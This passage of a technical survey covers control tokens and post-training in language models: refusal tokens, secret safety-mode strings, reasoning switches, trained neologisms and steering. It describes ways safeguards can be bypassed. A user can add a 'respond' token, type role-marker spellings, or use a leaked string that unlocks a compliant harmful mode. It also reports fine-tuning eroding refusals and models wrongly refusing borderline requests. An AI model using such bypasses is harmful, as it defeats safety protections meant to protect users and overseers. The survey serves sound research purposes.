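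If this definition is taken literally, almost nothing counts as expansion. Softmax probabilities are never exactly zero, so a base model with unlimited attempts would eventually write any finite answer. Researchers therefore have to set a practical limit on attempts, and their conclusion depends on which limit they choose.

Most of the evidence at such limits favours selection. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) summarises an earlier study in which standard training often raised pass@1 but did not raise pass@k for large k, and sometimes lowered pass@k. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' report, a base model solved 20 of 30 problems within 64 attempts and the reinforcement-trained model solved 19. The team cancelled a longer run because of this result, though they warn that 30 problems is a small sample and that other training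 recipes might do better.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got wrong before reinforcement learning but solved afterwards. The base model solved 23.5% of them on a single random attempt and all 29 within 64 attempts. Some of those successes may have been lucky, since a correct final answer doesn't guarantee sound reasoning.

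The training may often teach a model when to use an ability it already has. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites research showing that base models can already backtrack and check their work. It also cites an experiment by Wang and colleagues (2026) in which a short opening cue from the training data, such as "Alright" for a Qwen3 model, recovered much of the gain from reinforcement learning. An ordinary opening word can apparently serve partly as a control token if the model has learned to associate it with careful reasoning.

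The mathematics of standard reinforcement learning tends to keep a model within the base model's range. If every sampled answer to a problem is wrong, all the answers get the same score, so training provides no signal about how to change the model. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* argues that a suitable sequence of problems can overcome this.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training a model on steps it can already do gives it a new ability to build long solutions that were previously absent. Suppose a solution has ten steps and the base model gets each right half the time. It completes all ten in about 0.1% of attempts, so it has a 6% chance of solving the problem within 64 attempts. If training raises the reliability of each step to 90%, the model solves the whole problem in 35% of attempts.

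If training raises a model's success rate on a problem from 0.1% to 35% per attempt, whether this looks like a new ability depends on how many attempts the base model gets. The base model would probably fail in all of 64 attempts, but it would almost certainly succeed at least once in 10,000, and the training would then look like selection among answers the model could already produce. For a user who wants one correct answer, the higher success rate matters more than whether it is called a new ability or selection.

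Longer training may also add more than short training. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, accuracy seemed to have levelled off, but restarting training for another 2,000 steps raised it from 30.0% to 40.8%. The paper concludes that short runs mainly draw out existing abilities, while sustained runs can modestly improve reasoning. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites research finding that distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, also raises pass@k. That fits the selection view, because the stronger model supplies information that the base model lacks.

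All of these experiments are small. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) note in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* that laboratories already use about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. It would be risky to conclude from short runs on small models that training on that scale adds nothing.

### How long tuned behaviour lasts

A tuned default persists across conversations because it is stored in the weights, but later training can change them. Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that fine-tuning aligned chat models on harmless data could unintentionally weaken their safeguards. The loss on the new data does not penalize the model for losing its earlier refusals.

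Minder and colleagues measured the size of this effect in models with 3 billion parameters. After post-training, the models complied with about 2% of the harmful requests in one benchmark. Further training on 60,000 chemistry examples raised compliance to between 20% and 60%, depending on the model. When the team mixed in 3,000 safety examples from the original post-training data, compliance stayed at about 2%. A developer can therefore prevent much of the damage with relatively few examples, but has to anticipate it and keep the original safety data.

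Qi and colleagues later found that safety training has most of its effect on the first few tokens of a response. The output gradient rule suggests why. Suppose a training example starts with a refusal such as "I cannot help with that", and the model gave the first token a probability of 0.01. That token's row moves with weight 0.99. Once the refusal has begun, even a base model may expect the rest and give each further token a probability of 0.8. Their rows then move with weight only 0.2, so training changes much less at those positions.

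Some of what tuning teaches is shallower than the rest. Minder and colleagues found that refusals broke down in all their models when the conversation's format differed from the one in post-training, but the models' choices on questions about values barely changed. Developers who test only refusals in the usual format could therefore overestimate or underestimate how robust a model is.

### Early and late training compared

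If later training can weaken a behaviour, it might help to start teaching it earlier. Korbak and colleagues, whose "good" and "bad" tokens reduced toxicity in pretraining, also tried introducing these tokens partway through. They took models that had trained normally on 50% or 90% of the data and used conditional training for the remaining 1.6 billion or 330 million tokens. All runs trained on the same amount of text in the same order.

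The full pretraining runs did best on all three goals. For personal information, the score counts detected items per character of generated text:

| When the model learned the control tokens | Items per 1,000 characters |
|---|---|
| Throughout pretraining (3.3 billion tokens) | 1.3 |
| In the last 1.6 billion tokens | 1.8 |
| In the last 330 million tokens | 2.3 |

The difference was also large under adversarial prompts. For personal information, an automated search took ten rounds to get the pretrained model to the level a fine-tuned one reached after one round.

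New tokens put the fine-tuned models at a disadvantage. Korbak and colleagues followed Hewitt's advice and started the two new rows at the average of all existing rows plus a little noise. Even so, the models' general ability and their scores on the three goals dropped noticeably for the first 100 million tokens after the change. That is nearly a third of the shorter fine-tuning run, so adapting to unfamiliar tokens may explain part of the gap.

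The experiment varies the amount of labelled text as well as the timing. The model trained with labels from the start saw ten times as many labelled tokens as the one fine-tuned on 330 million. Korbak and colleagues therefore conclude that a model's alignment depends closely on how much feedback it receives in training. Ordinary fine-tuning may do even worse than their results suggest, since it typically uses much less than 10% of the training budget.

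Minder and colleagues separated the effects of timing and quantity more carefully. They inserted reflections into about 10% of the pretraining documents. Another model wrote these reflections in the first person, following a constitution, which is a written set of values. The reflections averaged 53 tokens and commented on the text before them. A special assistant token marked the start of each reflection. The model being trained received this token as input but was not trained to produce it.

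One model trained on the reflections throughout pretraining. Another trained on the same set of tokens, but the reflections came only in a final phase. Both then went through identical post-training on 300,000 conversations.

The timing of the reflections had a large effect on the model's values but little effect on its refusals. In moral dilemmas unlike anything in the training data, the model with early reflections chose the risky option 19 percentage points less often than the model with late reflections. It also scored 14 points higher on the harder questions about its constitution. But late reflections worked at least as well as early ones against attempts to get harmful answers.

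The advantage on the dilemmas was only about 4 points in smaller models, with 1.7 billion parameters and a fifth as much pretraining text. Minder and colleagues take this as a sign that early training matters more at larger scales, but they compared only two sizes, both far below those of leading models. They also measured choices by the probabilities of the listed options instead of letting the models write freely, because models this small often hedged or refused.

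The better choices in the dilemmas appeared only when the post-training conversations resembled the earlier reflections in style and values. Using the same assistant token in pretraining and post-training had a small effect by comparison. At least in these models, a shared token is not enough to carry values from one stage of training to the next unless the surrounding text is also similar.

Pretraining supplied some of the content. In one test, the team removed every post-training example that cited certain articles of the constitution. The model with early reflections still cited those articles 21% as often as it did after full post-training. A model with no reflections in pretraining never cited them, since it had never seen them.

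Early training has a similar advantage for specialised knowledge. In *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, Baek, Monti and colleagues (2026) mixed datasets of about 300 million tokens into the pretraining of a 1-billion-parameter model, then fine-tuned it on the same data. They compared it with a model trained on the data only in fine-tuning. Early exposure reduced the pretraining needed to reach the same loss by a factor of 1.75 on music notation, 1.56 on mathematical proofs and 1.4 on chemistry. The model also lost less general knowledge during fine-tuning.

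Baek and colleagues attribute this to slower overfitting when specialised text is only a small part of each batch. In pretraining, the model could train on the same data more than 30 times and still benefit. In fine-tuning, its loss on unseen examples began to rise after about five passes. Mixing general text into the fine-tuning data helped, but not enough to close the gap. The improvements in the loss itself were modest, at 0.8% to 2.0%. The researchers work for DatologyAI, a company that prepares training data.

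Early exposure was not always better, because long pretraining repeated music datasets of 3 or 30 million tokens so often that the model overfitted. For the 30-million-token dataset, adding the text only in the last tenth of pretraining worked better than adding it from the start.

Repeating a small set of handwritten examples throughout pretraining could be the wrong way to teach good conduct, since a dataset the size of LIMA's has far fewer than 30 million tokens. Korbak et al. and Minder et al. avoided this problem by using programs to label or annotate a large part of the corpus, which gave their models more varied examples.

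## Control tokens given a job during fine-tuning

A developer can teach a trained model a new control token by fine-tuning the model on examples that contain the token. With LoRA, the developer also has to include the token's embedding row in the parameters being trained. Almost every chatbot uses tokens taught this way to separate the user's text from its own.

### One conversation as the model receives it

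Mistral AI's documentation includes a short chat in which the user writes "Hello, how are you?", the model answers "Fine, and you?", and the user adds "I'm doing great!". To get the next reply, the program sends the model the whole chat, in order, as one sequence of IDs. The sequence begins with an ID for the start of the text. Each user message has an ID before it that opens an instruction and an ID after it that closes the instruction, while the model's answer is followed by an end ID. The model then generates "Glad to hear!" and another end ID, at which point the program stops.

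The opening and closing IDs are role markers, and the model's chat template is the rule for arranging them around the messages. The fine-tuning examples follow the same template, and the loss usually covers the replies and their end IDs. The role markers are only inputs, so training changes their input rows in whatever way helps to predict the replies. The end ID is also a token the model learns to predict, so training moves its output row towards the hidden states at the ends of replies. Without this training, a model might go on to write the user's next message. A later section covers how far models rely on role markers.

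Users can't produce a role marker's ID by typing if the program tokenizes each message separately, into ordinary tokens only, and then inserts the markers by number. But if the program first joins the markers and messages into one string and lets the tokenizer convert every marker's spelling into its special ID, a user who types that spelling gets the real marker.

### Tokens the developer supplies and tokens the model writes

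The program supplies the role markers in this chat, but the model generates the end ID. Similarly, either the developer or the model can produce a token that sets behaviour. Let c be this control token, x the rest of the prompt and y the response. If the developer supplies c, the model samples y from p(y | x, c). If the model generates c at the start of its response, the result is a mixture of these distributions, with each possible c weighted by p(c | x), like the earlier mixture over kinds of text.

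A supplied control token fails if the model ignores it, and one that the model generates itself can also fail because the model generates the wrong token. Once a token is in the context, the model processes it the same way whether it was supplied or generated. The developer can therefore intervene by inserting the token, forbidding it or changing its probability.

OpenAI's open gpt-oss models use both kinds. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives an example in which a user asks about the weather in San Francisco. The program supplies the role markers, and a system message lists three channels: analysis, commentary and final. The model must label each of its messages with one of them. It first writes in the analysis channel that it needs the weather function, then opens a message in the commentary channel with the function's name and the city. A marker at the end of that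 message signals the program to run the function.

### The refusal token

In *Refusal Tokens*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) made a model's refusals adjustable by using a token that the model generates. They fine-tuned the Llama-3 8B base model on ordinary chat data, about 10,000 refusals, and about 1,000 borderline examples, in which the request resembles one the model should refuse but deserves an answer. They put a new "refuse" token at the start of each refusal and a new "respond" token at the start of every other response.

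The model writes this token before anything else, so the program can read its probability before the answer begins. It inserts the refusal token if

p(refuse | x) > T

where the developer chooses the threshold T. Suppose the probability is 0.3. Ordinary sampling would produce the refusal token in 30% of attempts. With T = 0.1 the program always inserts it, and with T = 0.5 it never does. A developer can also add a constant B to the token's score, which multiplies its odds by e^B. Jain and colleagues used B = 4 in one test, enough to raise a probability of 2% to about 53%.

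They tested the models on 1,000 requests that should be refused and 379 borderline ones that shouldn't. The requests that should be refused fell into five categories. The table shows two: requests that treat the model as a person, such as asking for its opinions, and questions with no definite answer.

| Setting | Refused: treats model as a person | Refused: no definite answer | Refused: borderline (wrongly) | F1 |
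|---|---|---|---|---|
| No token | 84.0% | 80.4% | 18.2% | 0.918 |
| One refusal token, ordinary sampling | 87.8% | 85.8% | 13.3% | 0.940 |
| One refusal token, T = 0.1 | 93.8% | 88.5% | 22.8% | 0.938 |
| A token per category, ordinary sampling | 85.2% | 85.6% | 11.6% | 0.935 |
| A token per category, T = 0.1 for these two | 90.1% | 93.6% | 11.9% | 0.946 |

With a single token, lowering the threshold makes the model refuse more of the requests that deserve refusal, but wrong refusals rise from 13.3% to 22.8%. Separate tokens avoid most of this increase, because the developer can lower the threshold only for the categories that need it. The F1 score, which combines missed and wrong refusals, is nearly the same for both methods because most of the test requests deserve refusal. A model that refused everything would still score 0.84.

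The borderline examples had a larger effect than the token. Without them in training, the model wrongly refused 31.8% of borderline requests with no token and 32.9% with one. In another experiment, training on 200 refusals of questions about recent events was enough to make a model refuse more questions of other kinds. The token reduced this spread, but less as the number of refusals grew. The token lets the developer adjust the model's decision, but the quality of that decision depends on the training examples.

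The text after the token usually matched it. When the model generated the single refusal token, it then refused 97% of the time. In many of the exceptions, it gave a disclaimer and then an answer, such as a statement that it has no opinions followed by a summary of climate science. After the "respond" token, it still refused 14% of the time.

Jain and colleagues switched the refusal token off completely on XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts. Refusals of unsafe prompts fell from 90.5% to 63.5%, and refusals of safe prompts from 16.4% to 5.6%. The model therefore still made most of its refusals without the token. The ordinary chat data may explain part of this, since a model trained on that data alone refused 55% of the unsafe requests in the main test.

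The remaining refusals offer some protection against a user who adds the "respond" token to get around the model's safeguards. Jain and colleagues point out that a company can filter this token from requests to its servers. This filtering isn't possible when people run the model on their own computers.

### Secret strings as safety switches

A refusal token switches a model between two outcomes, but a developer may want several safety policies in one model. In *Efficient Switchable Safety Control in LLMs via Magic-Token-Guided Co-Training*, Si, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B to respond to risky prompts in three ways. The positive mode gives a safe and helpful answer, the negative mode complies without restrictions, and the rejective mode refuses. The negative mode is for a company's internal testing of other safeguards.

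The team had Qwen3-8B write all three responses to each of about 11,000 English and 16,500 Chinese prompts. They put a different random eight-character string in the system prompt for each mode, mixed in ordinary conversations, and fine-tuned the model with the usual next-token loss. The team calls these strings magic tokens, but a tokenizer would normally split each one into several tokens. The strings work as supplied labels, like the invented web addresses described earlier, except that their pieces have no useful meaning to the model before training.

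One version also learned two policies, "policy:en-US", based on US norms, and "policy:zh-CN", based on Chinese regulations. The team scored each response 0 if it was harmful, 1 if it was a refusal and 2 if it was safe and helpful, then converted the average to a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model and system prompt | English average | Chinese average |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 78.29 | 73.66 |
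| Trained model, positive string and policy label | 97.45 | 95.13 |
| Trained model, random string it never saw | 90.83 | 88.27 |
| Trained model, no system prompt | 93.97 | 91.51 |

When given an invalid string, the model did not choose evenly among its modes. An even mixture would score about 62, judging by the responses an English-only version gave in each mode. Si and colleagues attribute the safe fallback to behaviour inherited from Qwen3-8B. That can't be the whole reason, because the fallback scores are well above the original model's. Some of the positive training must have carried over to prompts without the string. The scores are also averages, so a score of 90.83 could include no harmful responses or as many as 9%.

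The high scores don't show that the policy labels had much effect. All the English training prompts used the US policy and all the Chinese ones used the Chinese policy, so the model could have learned to apply the right policy from the prompt's language, without using the label. Separate English and Chinese models without policy labels got almost the same scores, 97.55 and 95.03. Pairing English prompts with the Chinese label would be a better test.

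The mode strings clearly affected the response, because each prompt appeared in training with all three. In the English-only version, the positive string produced a positive response 95.8% of the time, and the rejective string produced a refusal 88.6% of the time. The negative string produced a harmful response only 67.8% of the time. Some of the test prompts were harmless, so there was nothing harmful to write, but the rate was still only 71% on XSTest's unsafe prompts.

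The negative mode also creates a risk that the original training did not. Anyone who learns its string and can put it in the system prompt gets a model trained to comply with harmful requests. Si and colleagues keep the strings on the server, so the protection depends on keeping them secret.

### Switches for reasoning

The most widely used behavioural switches turn reasoning on or off. Many current models write a long chain of thought before they answer, which improves their answers to difficult questions but takes time and money. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues at Alibaba, 2025) describes models that can work either way. A user chooses by adding "/think" or "/no_think" to a message. These flags are ordinary text, since users have to type them. Two designated tokens, which the model normally generates itself, mark the start and end of its chain of thought.

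The Qwen team first trained the largest Qwen3 models to reason, then fine-tuned them on a mixture of examples with and without thinking. In the "/no_think" examples, the response began with an empty thought, where the end marker directly follows the start marker. Some thinking examples had no flag, which made thinking the default. In longer conversations, the team inserted flags at random and trained the models to follow the latest one. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the models for responding correctly to the flags. The smaller models learned both modes from the larger ones' outputs.

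On the team's own test of conversations with randomly placed flags, Qwen3-32B scored 88.7 after the mixed fine-tuning and 98.9 after reinforcement learning. Those two stages lowered its thinking-mode score on a mathematics competition from 83.8 to 81.4.

*Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) explains that a software setting can insert the empty thought at the start of the model's response, so developers don't have to rely on the model following the flag. The model then continues from tokens it would otherwise have generated itself.

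### Reasoning that continues after the switch

A model given an empty thought may still reason in its answer. In *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen3-8B on problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. It averaged 11,395 tokens and got 63% right in thinking mode, compared with 4,062 tokens and 24% in no-think mode. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older model without a thinking mode, used 1,729 tokens and got 7% right. The switch had a large effect, but the no-think answers still contained phrases such as "Wait" followed by corrections.

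Another language model classified 92–100% of no-think responses from three Qwen3 models as containing reasoning outside the thought. Whether this means the switch failed depends on what it is supposed to do. The study's sample prompt includes the instruction to "reason step by step", so written working in the answer may simply follow the user's request. The number of words such as "wait" and "hmm" is better evidence of the switch's effect. On 500 maths problems, Qwen3-8B's responses contained 83,703 of these words in thinking mode and 646 in no-think mode, while the older model's responses contained none.

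Wang and colleagues then trained their own models to find out what strengthens the switch. The switch worked best with more data, a larger share of no-think examples, different questions for the two modes, and training on reasoning before mixing the modes. Combining a larger dataset with this two-phase order cut the average no-think response from 1,085 to 585 tokens and the number of reflective words from 5,917 to 522, while accuracy stayed at about 63%.

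Reasoning that leaks into no-think mode can improve answers. In one comparison, a model trained only in no-think mode got 53% of the maths problems right, using 430 tokens on average. A model trained in both modes got 77% right in no-think mode, but used 2,971 tokens. Comparing the two on accuracy alone would therefore favour the model that obeyed its switch less well.

Later training can weaken the switch between thinking and no-think modes, because reinforcement learning rewards correct answers and reasoning produces more of them. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) found that much of the improvement from reinforcement learning in no-think mode came from thinking behaviour leaking into it. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026), from some of the same researchers as *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, argues that better training may not be enough because both modes share feed-forward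 networks. It gives each mode a separate path through the model, and the control token selects the path. This made no-think responses shorter and leaked much less reasoning into them, but it requires changing the architecture.

### From text flags to API settings

Other developers put the switch in different places. *S1Arena-MM* (2026) describes the prompts for several recent open models, and *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026) lists the settings it used for closed models.

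| Model | How the developer sets reasoning | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | Flag in a message, or a software setting | Ordinary text, or an empty thought |
| gpt-oss | Effort level | A line of ordinary text, such as "reasoning: low" |
| Qwen3.5 | Thinking off | An empty thought |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Effort level | An added line in the prompt |
| Gemma 4 | Thinking on | A thinking flag in the prompt |
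| Claude Opus 5.5 | Effort level; thinking can't be disabled | Not visible to the user |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Effort level, including "none" | Not visible to the user |

For the closed models, the developer sets a parameter in a request. The company's software might turn it into a token, a line of text or a limit on length, and the developer can't tell which from the parameter's name.

A program can accept a setting that the model doesn't follow. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) ran gpt-oss-20b with its reasoning effort set to "none", and the model wrote an analysis message in all 1,000 responses. A system message with the words "detailed thinking off" didn't stop it either. The prompts in *HRBench* (2026) list only low, medium and high effort for gpt-oss. If the model was trained only on those levels, it had no examples that taught it to skip reasoning when the effort was "none".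 The mistake also affected the evaluation, because the scoring program treated the responses as having no reasoning to remove and failed to find an answer in 95 logic responses.

Conflicting signals can also reduce a model's accuracy. *S1Arena-MM* gave some models the thinking-mode prompt but supplied an empty thought. For Qwen3.8-27B and the Gemma 4 models, this prompt differs from the thinking-off prompt by the effort line or the thinking flag. Accuracy on images and video was 2.0 to 6.4 points lower than with thinking off, although the models wrote no thought in either case.

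### Ending a thought

In thinking mode, the model has to generate the end marker before it can answer. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) found that the thinking versions of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3.5-4B sometimes kept reasoning until they ran out of room, without ever generating the marker. With no limit on reasoning, their benchmark scores fell to nearly zero. The report suggests that the smallest models probably had too little reinforcement learning on their own outputs, since larger models in the same families stopped much more reliably.

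Some models also write control tokens to track the length of their thinking. *HRBench* prompts ByteDance's Seed-OSS to choose a token budget and to note, between special markers, how many tokens it has used and how many remain. The model then conditions on its own count, so a wrong count can make it stop at the wrong point.

A program can count the tokens in a thought exactly. In Qwen3's version, the program interrupts the thought at a chosen length and inserts a sentence saying that time is limited and the model must now give its solution. It then adds the end marker, and the model answers from its unfinished reasoning. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* notes that the team never trained the model to do this directly, and that the ability appeared after training on both full and empty thoughts. The *Mellum2* team used a similar limit of 32,000 tokens, and the program ended the thought if the model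 had not done so by then.

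## Training a new token while the model stays frozen

Fine-tuning a model to follow a control token also changes weights that the model uses for every other prompt. A developer can avoid this by training only the new token's vector. They append a row e to the embedding matrix, freeze everything else, and put the token into prompts whose responses show the wanted behaviour. Training then searches for the row that makes those responses most likely:

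minimise over e: average of −log p(response | prompt containing e)

Training changes only e, the new token's embedding, so a prompt without the token gives the same output as before. Backpropagation must still pass through every layer to find the gradient for e.

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) propose calling such a token a neologism, meaning a newly coined word. They argue that people and language models divide the world into different concepts, and that new words could name those concepts for both. Their first examples were a word that controlled response length and another that made responses more varied.

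### Prompt tuning

The method descends from prompt tuning, which Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) introduced in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*. They put trainable vectors, usually 100, in front of the input to a frozen copy of Google's T5 model. They trained a separate set of vectors for each of the eight language-understanding tasks in the SuperGLUE benchmark. A neologism works the same way but uses only one or a few vectors, which can appear anywhere in a sentence.

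Small T5 models with trained prompts scored well below fully fine-tuned copies, but at 11 billion parameters the difference disappeared, even though prompt tuning used over 20,000 times fewer task-specific parameters than fine-tuning. Most model sizes needed more than one trained vector to do well, but the largest did well with just one. Lester and colleagues suggest that a larger model needs less signal to produce a given behaviour.

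*Prefix-Tuning* (Li and Liang, 2021) trains vectors at every layer instead of only at the input, and found that performance dropped significantly when only the input vectors were trainable. The T5 results suggest that this drop shrinks as models grow.

### Seven new words for Gemma

*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* tested single tokens on Gemma-3-4B-IT, an instruction-tuned Google model with 4 billion parameters. For each style, a stronger model answered 700 questions from the LIMA dataset three times each, which gave 2,100 training examples per token. Every prompt ended with "Give me a {token} answer." The token's row began as a copy of an unrelated word's row. That word was "accurate" for the three styles that concern length and "single" for the other four.

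The team then used 100 new questions to measure how far each token moved Gemma from its default towards the training examples:

gap closed = (score with token − default score) / (training examples' score − default score)

| Wanted behaviour | Default | Training examples | Gap closed, preference loss | Gap closed, likelihood loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 778 words | 1,512 words | 36% | 4% |
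| Short answers | 787 words | 90 words | 105% | 103% |
| One sentence | 42.9 sentences | 1.2 sentences | 98% | 99% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 0.3% of words | 9.0% of words | 103% | 30% |
| Flattery | 1.6 out of 10 | 8.5 out of 10 | 103% | 65% |
| Refusal | 1.3 out of 10 | 9.1 out of 10 | 95% | 79% |
| Wrong answers | 1.3 out of 10 | 7.6 out of 10 | 103% | 110% |
| Average | | | 92% | 70% |

The likelihood loss is the ordinary next-token loss on the wanted responses. The preference loss also uses a rejected response to each question, in this case Gemma's default answer. Let r(y) be the change in a response's log-probability since training began. The loss is

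−log σ(β · (r(chosen) − r(rejected))) − log σ(β · r(chosen))

The first term favours the chosen response over the rejected one, and the second keeps the chosen response likely in absolute terms. With β = 0.2, the loss starts at about 1.39. If the chosen response's log-probability rises by 10 and the rejected one's falls by 5, the loss drops to about 0.18.

The preference loss helped most with "like", flattery and long answers. A probable reason for the first two is that most words in a flattering answer, for example, would also fit an ordinary one. The likelihood loss trains the vector to predict all of these words, while the preference loss compares the two answers, which largely cancels what they share.

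Even with the preference loss, the token for long answers raised the average length only to about 1,040 words. The vector may not be the main obstacle, because replacing the token with a paragraph of English demanding exhaustive detail closed only 39% of the gap. Gemma seems to have a strong tendency to end its answers at a certain length, and the training examples came from a stronger model.

The tokens also depended on the wording around them. Averaged over five of the behaviours, they closed about 100% of the gap when placed in the sentence used in training, but only 75% across a set of four phrasings. Training on ten phrasings plus six negated ones, such as "Give me a not {token} answer", raised this to 96%. That training also ran for about ten times as many steps, which may explain part of the improvement.

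### Asking a model what its new word means

The token works like a word in a sentence, so people can ask the model about it. The team calls this self-verbalisation. When the team asked Gemma for ten synonyms of the one-sentence token, the answer included "lack" and a claim that the word was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without".

The etymology was invented, but the synonym was useful. The team tested it by replacing the token with the model's description and measuring whether that produced the same behaviour, which they call a plug-in test. "Give me a lack answer" cut Gemma's average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Gemma's tiramisu recipe read, in part, "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." The same word cut the median response of Gemini-2.5-Flash, which never had the token, from 37 sentences to 4. The team calls "lack" a machine-only synonym because people wouldn't normally use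 it to ask for brevity. Both models come from Google and may share training data, so the word might not work on other models.

To get fuller descriptions, the team asked Gemma twelve questions about each token and had a Gemini model condense the answers into an instruction. These instructions closed 83% of the gap on average, compared with 92% for the tokens themselves. The best single-word synonyms closed 39%, and the team could identify those only after testing them.

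Some of the synonyms describe the token's starting value instead of what it learned. For the "like" token, Gemma offered "solitary", "lone" and "isolated", which are synonyms of "single", the word whose row the token started from. None of them closed more than 5% of the gap. The short-answer token started from "accurate" and produced "exact", "precise" and "accurate". A developer who relied on such answers to learn what a vector does could be badly misled.

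Passing the plug-in test doesn't prove that a description means the same as the token either, because the test compares one measured property rather than the whole range of continuations. The training examples for wrong answers were meant to be factually incorrect, but the instruction asked for random words or strings of characters. It still closed 127% of the gap, because gibberish is also wrong.

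### Comparison with LoRA and plain requests

Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) compared training a new token with using LoRA in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*. They trained Mistral 7B Instruct to give answers of under 50 words, and separately to write for young schoolchildren. Both methods used the same 1,030 questions and responses, the same preference loss and the same learning rate. The token had 4,096 trainable numbers and LoRA had 3.4 million.

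| Method | Gap closed, short answers | Gap closed, answers for children |
|---|---|---|
| New token | 95.5% | 69.2% |
| LoRA | −16.5% | 60.3% |
| Plain English instruction | 94.8% | 85.7% |
| Both new tokens in one prompt | 84.5% | 23.4% |

LoRA's negative score comes from responses that repeated the same sentences until they reached the token limit. Measured by the median response, LoRA closed 86.9% of the gap. Park and colleagues did not look for the best LoRA settings, which they say limits the comparison. A learning rate that suits a token's single vector may not suit LoRA's 3.4 million numbers, so the table shows that a token can work well but gives little evidence of how good LoRA could be.

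The token had 832 times fewer trainable numbers, but each pass through the data took only about 37% less time, because backpropagation still went through the whole model.

The plain instruction did about as well as the token in one case and clearly better in the other, without any training. For behaviour that is easy to describe, a developer may therefore gain little from a new token beyond a shorter prompt.

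### Comparison with steering vectors

A steering vector acts further inside the model. While the model runs, a program adds the same vector w to the hidden state at every position in a chosen layer:

h ← h + αw

The number α sets the strength of w. A simple way to find w, which needs no backpropagation, is to average the hidden states over texts that show a concept and subtract the average over texts that don't. A new token is instead placed in the input at one position and influences later text through attention, so the program that runs the model doesn't have to change.

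In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared many such methods on instruction-tuned Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They tested two layers in each model, with 500 concepts per layer and 144 training examples per concept. A language model gave each response 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The final score was the harmonic mean of the three, so marks of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a single 0 makes the final score 0. This penalises steering that forces the concept into the text but makes the response less fluent or stops it from following the instruction.

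Plain prompting came first and fine-tuning second. Among the steering methods, only the paper's own, which trains the vector by gradient descent, was competitive. Sparse autoencoders, which are networks that split hidden states into many separate features without labelled data, did poorly. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, later brought them close to LoRA's score by selecting and labelling the features with a supervised procedure. A poor choice of features therefore partly explains the earlier result, but coming close to LoRA still doesn't put sparse autoencoders ahead of prompting.

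The Gemma team also trained tokens for five *AxBench* concepts, such as references to islands. The tokens scored about 1.79 on average, and prompts that described the concept in words scored 1.82. These scores aren't comparable with those in *AxBench* itself, because the model and the judge were different and each token had about 2,000 training examples.

Trained vectors are more useful when examples define a behaviour better than words can. One of the Gemma team's tokens stood for answers to which a Gemini model would assign a higher probability than to a reference answer, which is hard to put into an instruction. Gemma produced such answers 28% of the time with five examples in the prompt and 67% of the time with the trained token. *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues, 2026) reports that trained tokens beat written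 instructions even on behaviours that a program can check, and that using both together worked better still.

### Combining safety tokens

Safety policies are another case where examples may help, because the line between allowed and forbidden requests is hard to describe briefly. *MOSAIC* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained a few tokens for each of five topics that a service might want to block for children: addiction, alcohol, betting, horror and sex. Ordinary chat models answer the requests in its dataset. A developer puts the tokens for the blocked topics before the user's message, and the model should refuse requests on those topics and answer all others.

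For requests that the model should refuse, the training target was a fixed refusal. For the others, the loss included the term

KL(p without tokens ‖ p with tokens)

which penalises the tokens for changing the frozen model's normal predictions. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B with one and with four blocked topics.

| Method | Correct refusals, 1 topic | Correct refusals, 4 topics | Wrong refusals, 1 topic | Wrong refusals, 4 topics |
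|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written policy in the prompt | 76.7% | 44.5% | 10.2% | 13.9% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 99.4% | 98.9% | 7.3% | 6.1% |
| MOSAIC, 2 tokens per topic | 99.8% | 100.0% | 7.1% | 5.9% |
| MOSAIC, 5 tokens per topic | 99.8% | 100.0% | 4.3% | 1.8% |

The written policy became less effective as it grew longer, while the tokens remained effective. The tokens' advantage over LoRA is a lower rate of wrong refusals, and some of that may come from the KL term, which the LoRA model's training lacked. Wrong refusals fell as the number of blocked topics rose from one to four, which Peng and colleagues attribute to training on several topics at once. The test may also get easier, since blocking four of the five topics leaves only one that the model could confuse with them.

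These results depend on training the tokens in combination. When the team trained each topic's tokens separately and then used them together, correct refusals fell to around 50% with two topics and 33% with three, as you would expect if one topic's tokens worked and suppressed the rest. Park and colleagues' two tokens, also trained separately, interfered with each other similarly. A developer can still add a topic later without retraining the old tokens. In a test that froze the existing tokens and trained only those for the new topic, correct refusals stayed above 99%.

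Separately trained tokens can work together if each was trained on tasks that combine its skill with others. In *Skill Neologisms*, Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar (2026) fine-tuned a small Qwen model on seven operations on digits, such as sorting them or adding 1 to each. They then froze the model and taught it two further operations, using 20 new tokens for each. They tested each new operation together with a familiar one that had been missing from the tokens' training data. When the tokens had been trained only on single operations, accuracy was 36% for one new operation and 46% for the other. Training on chains of up to three operations raised accuracy to 85% and 72%.

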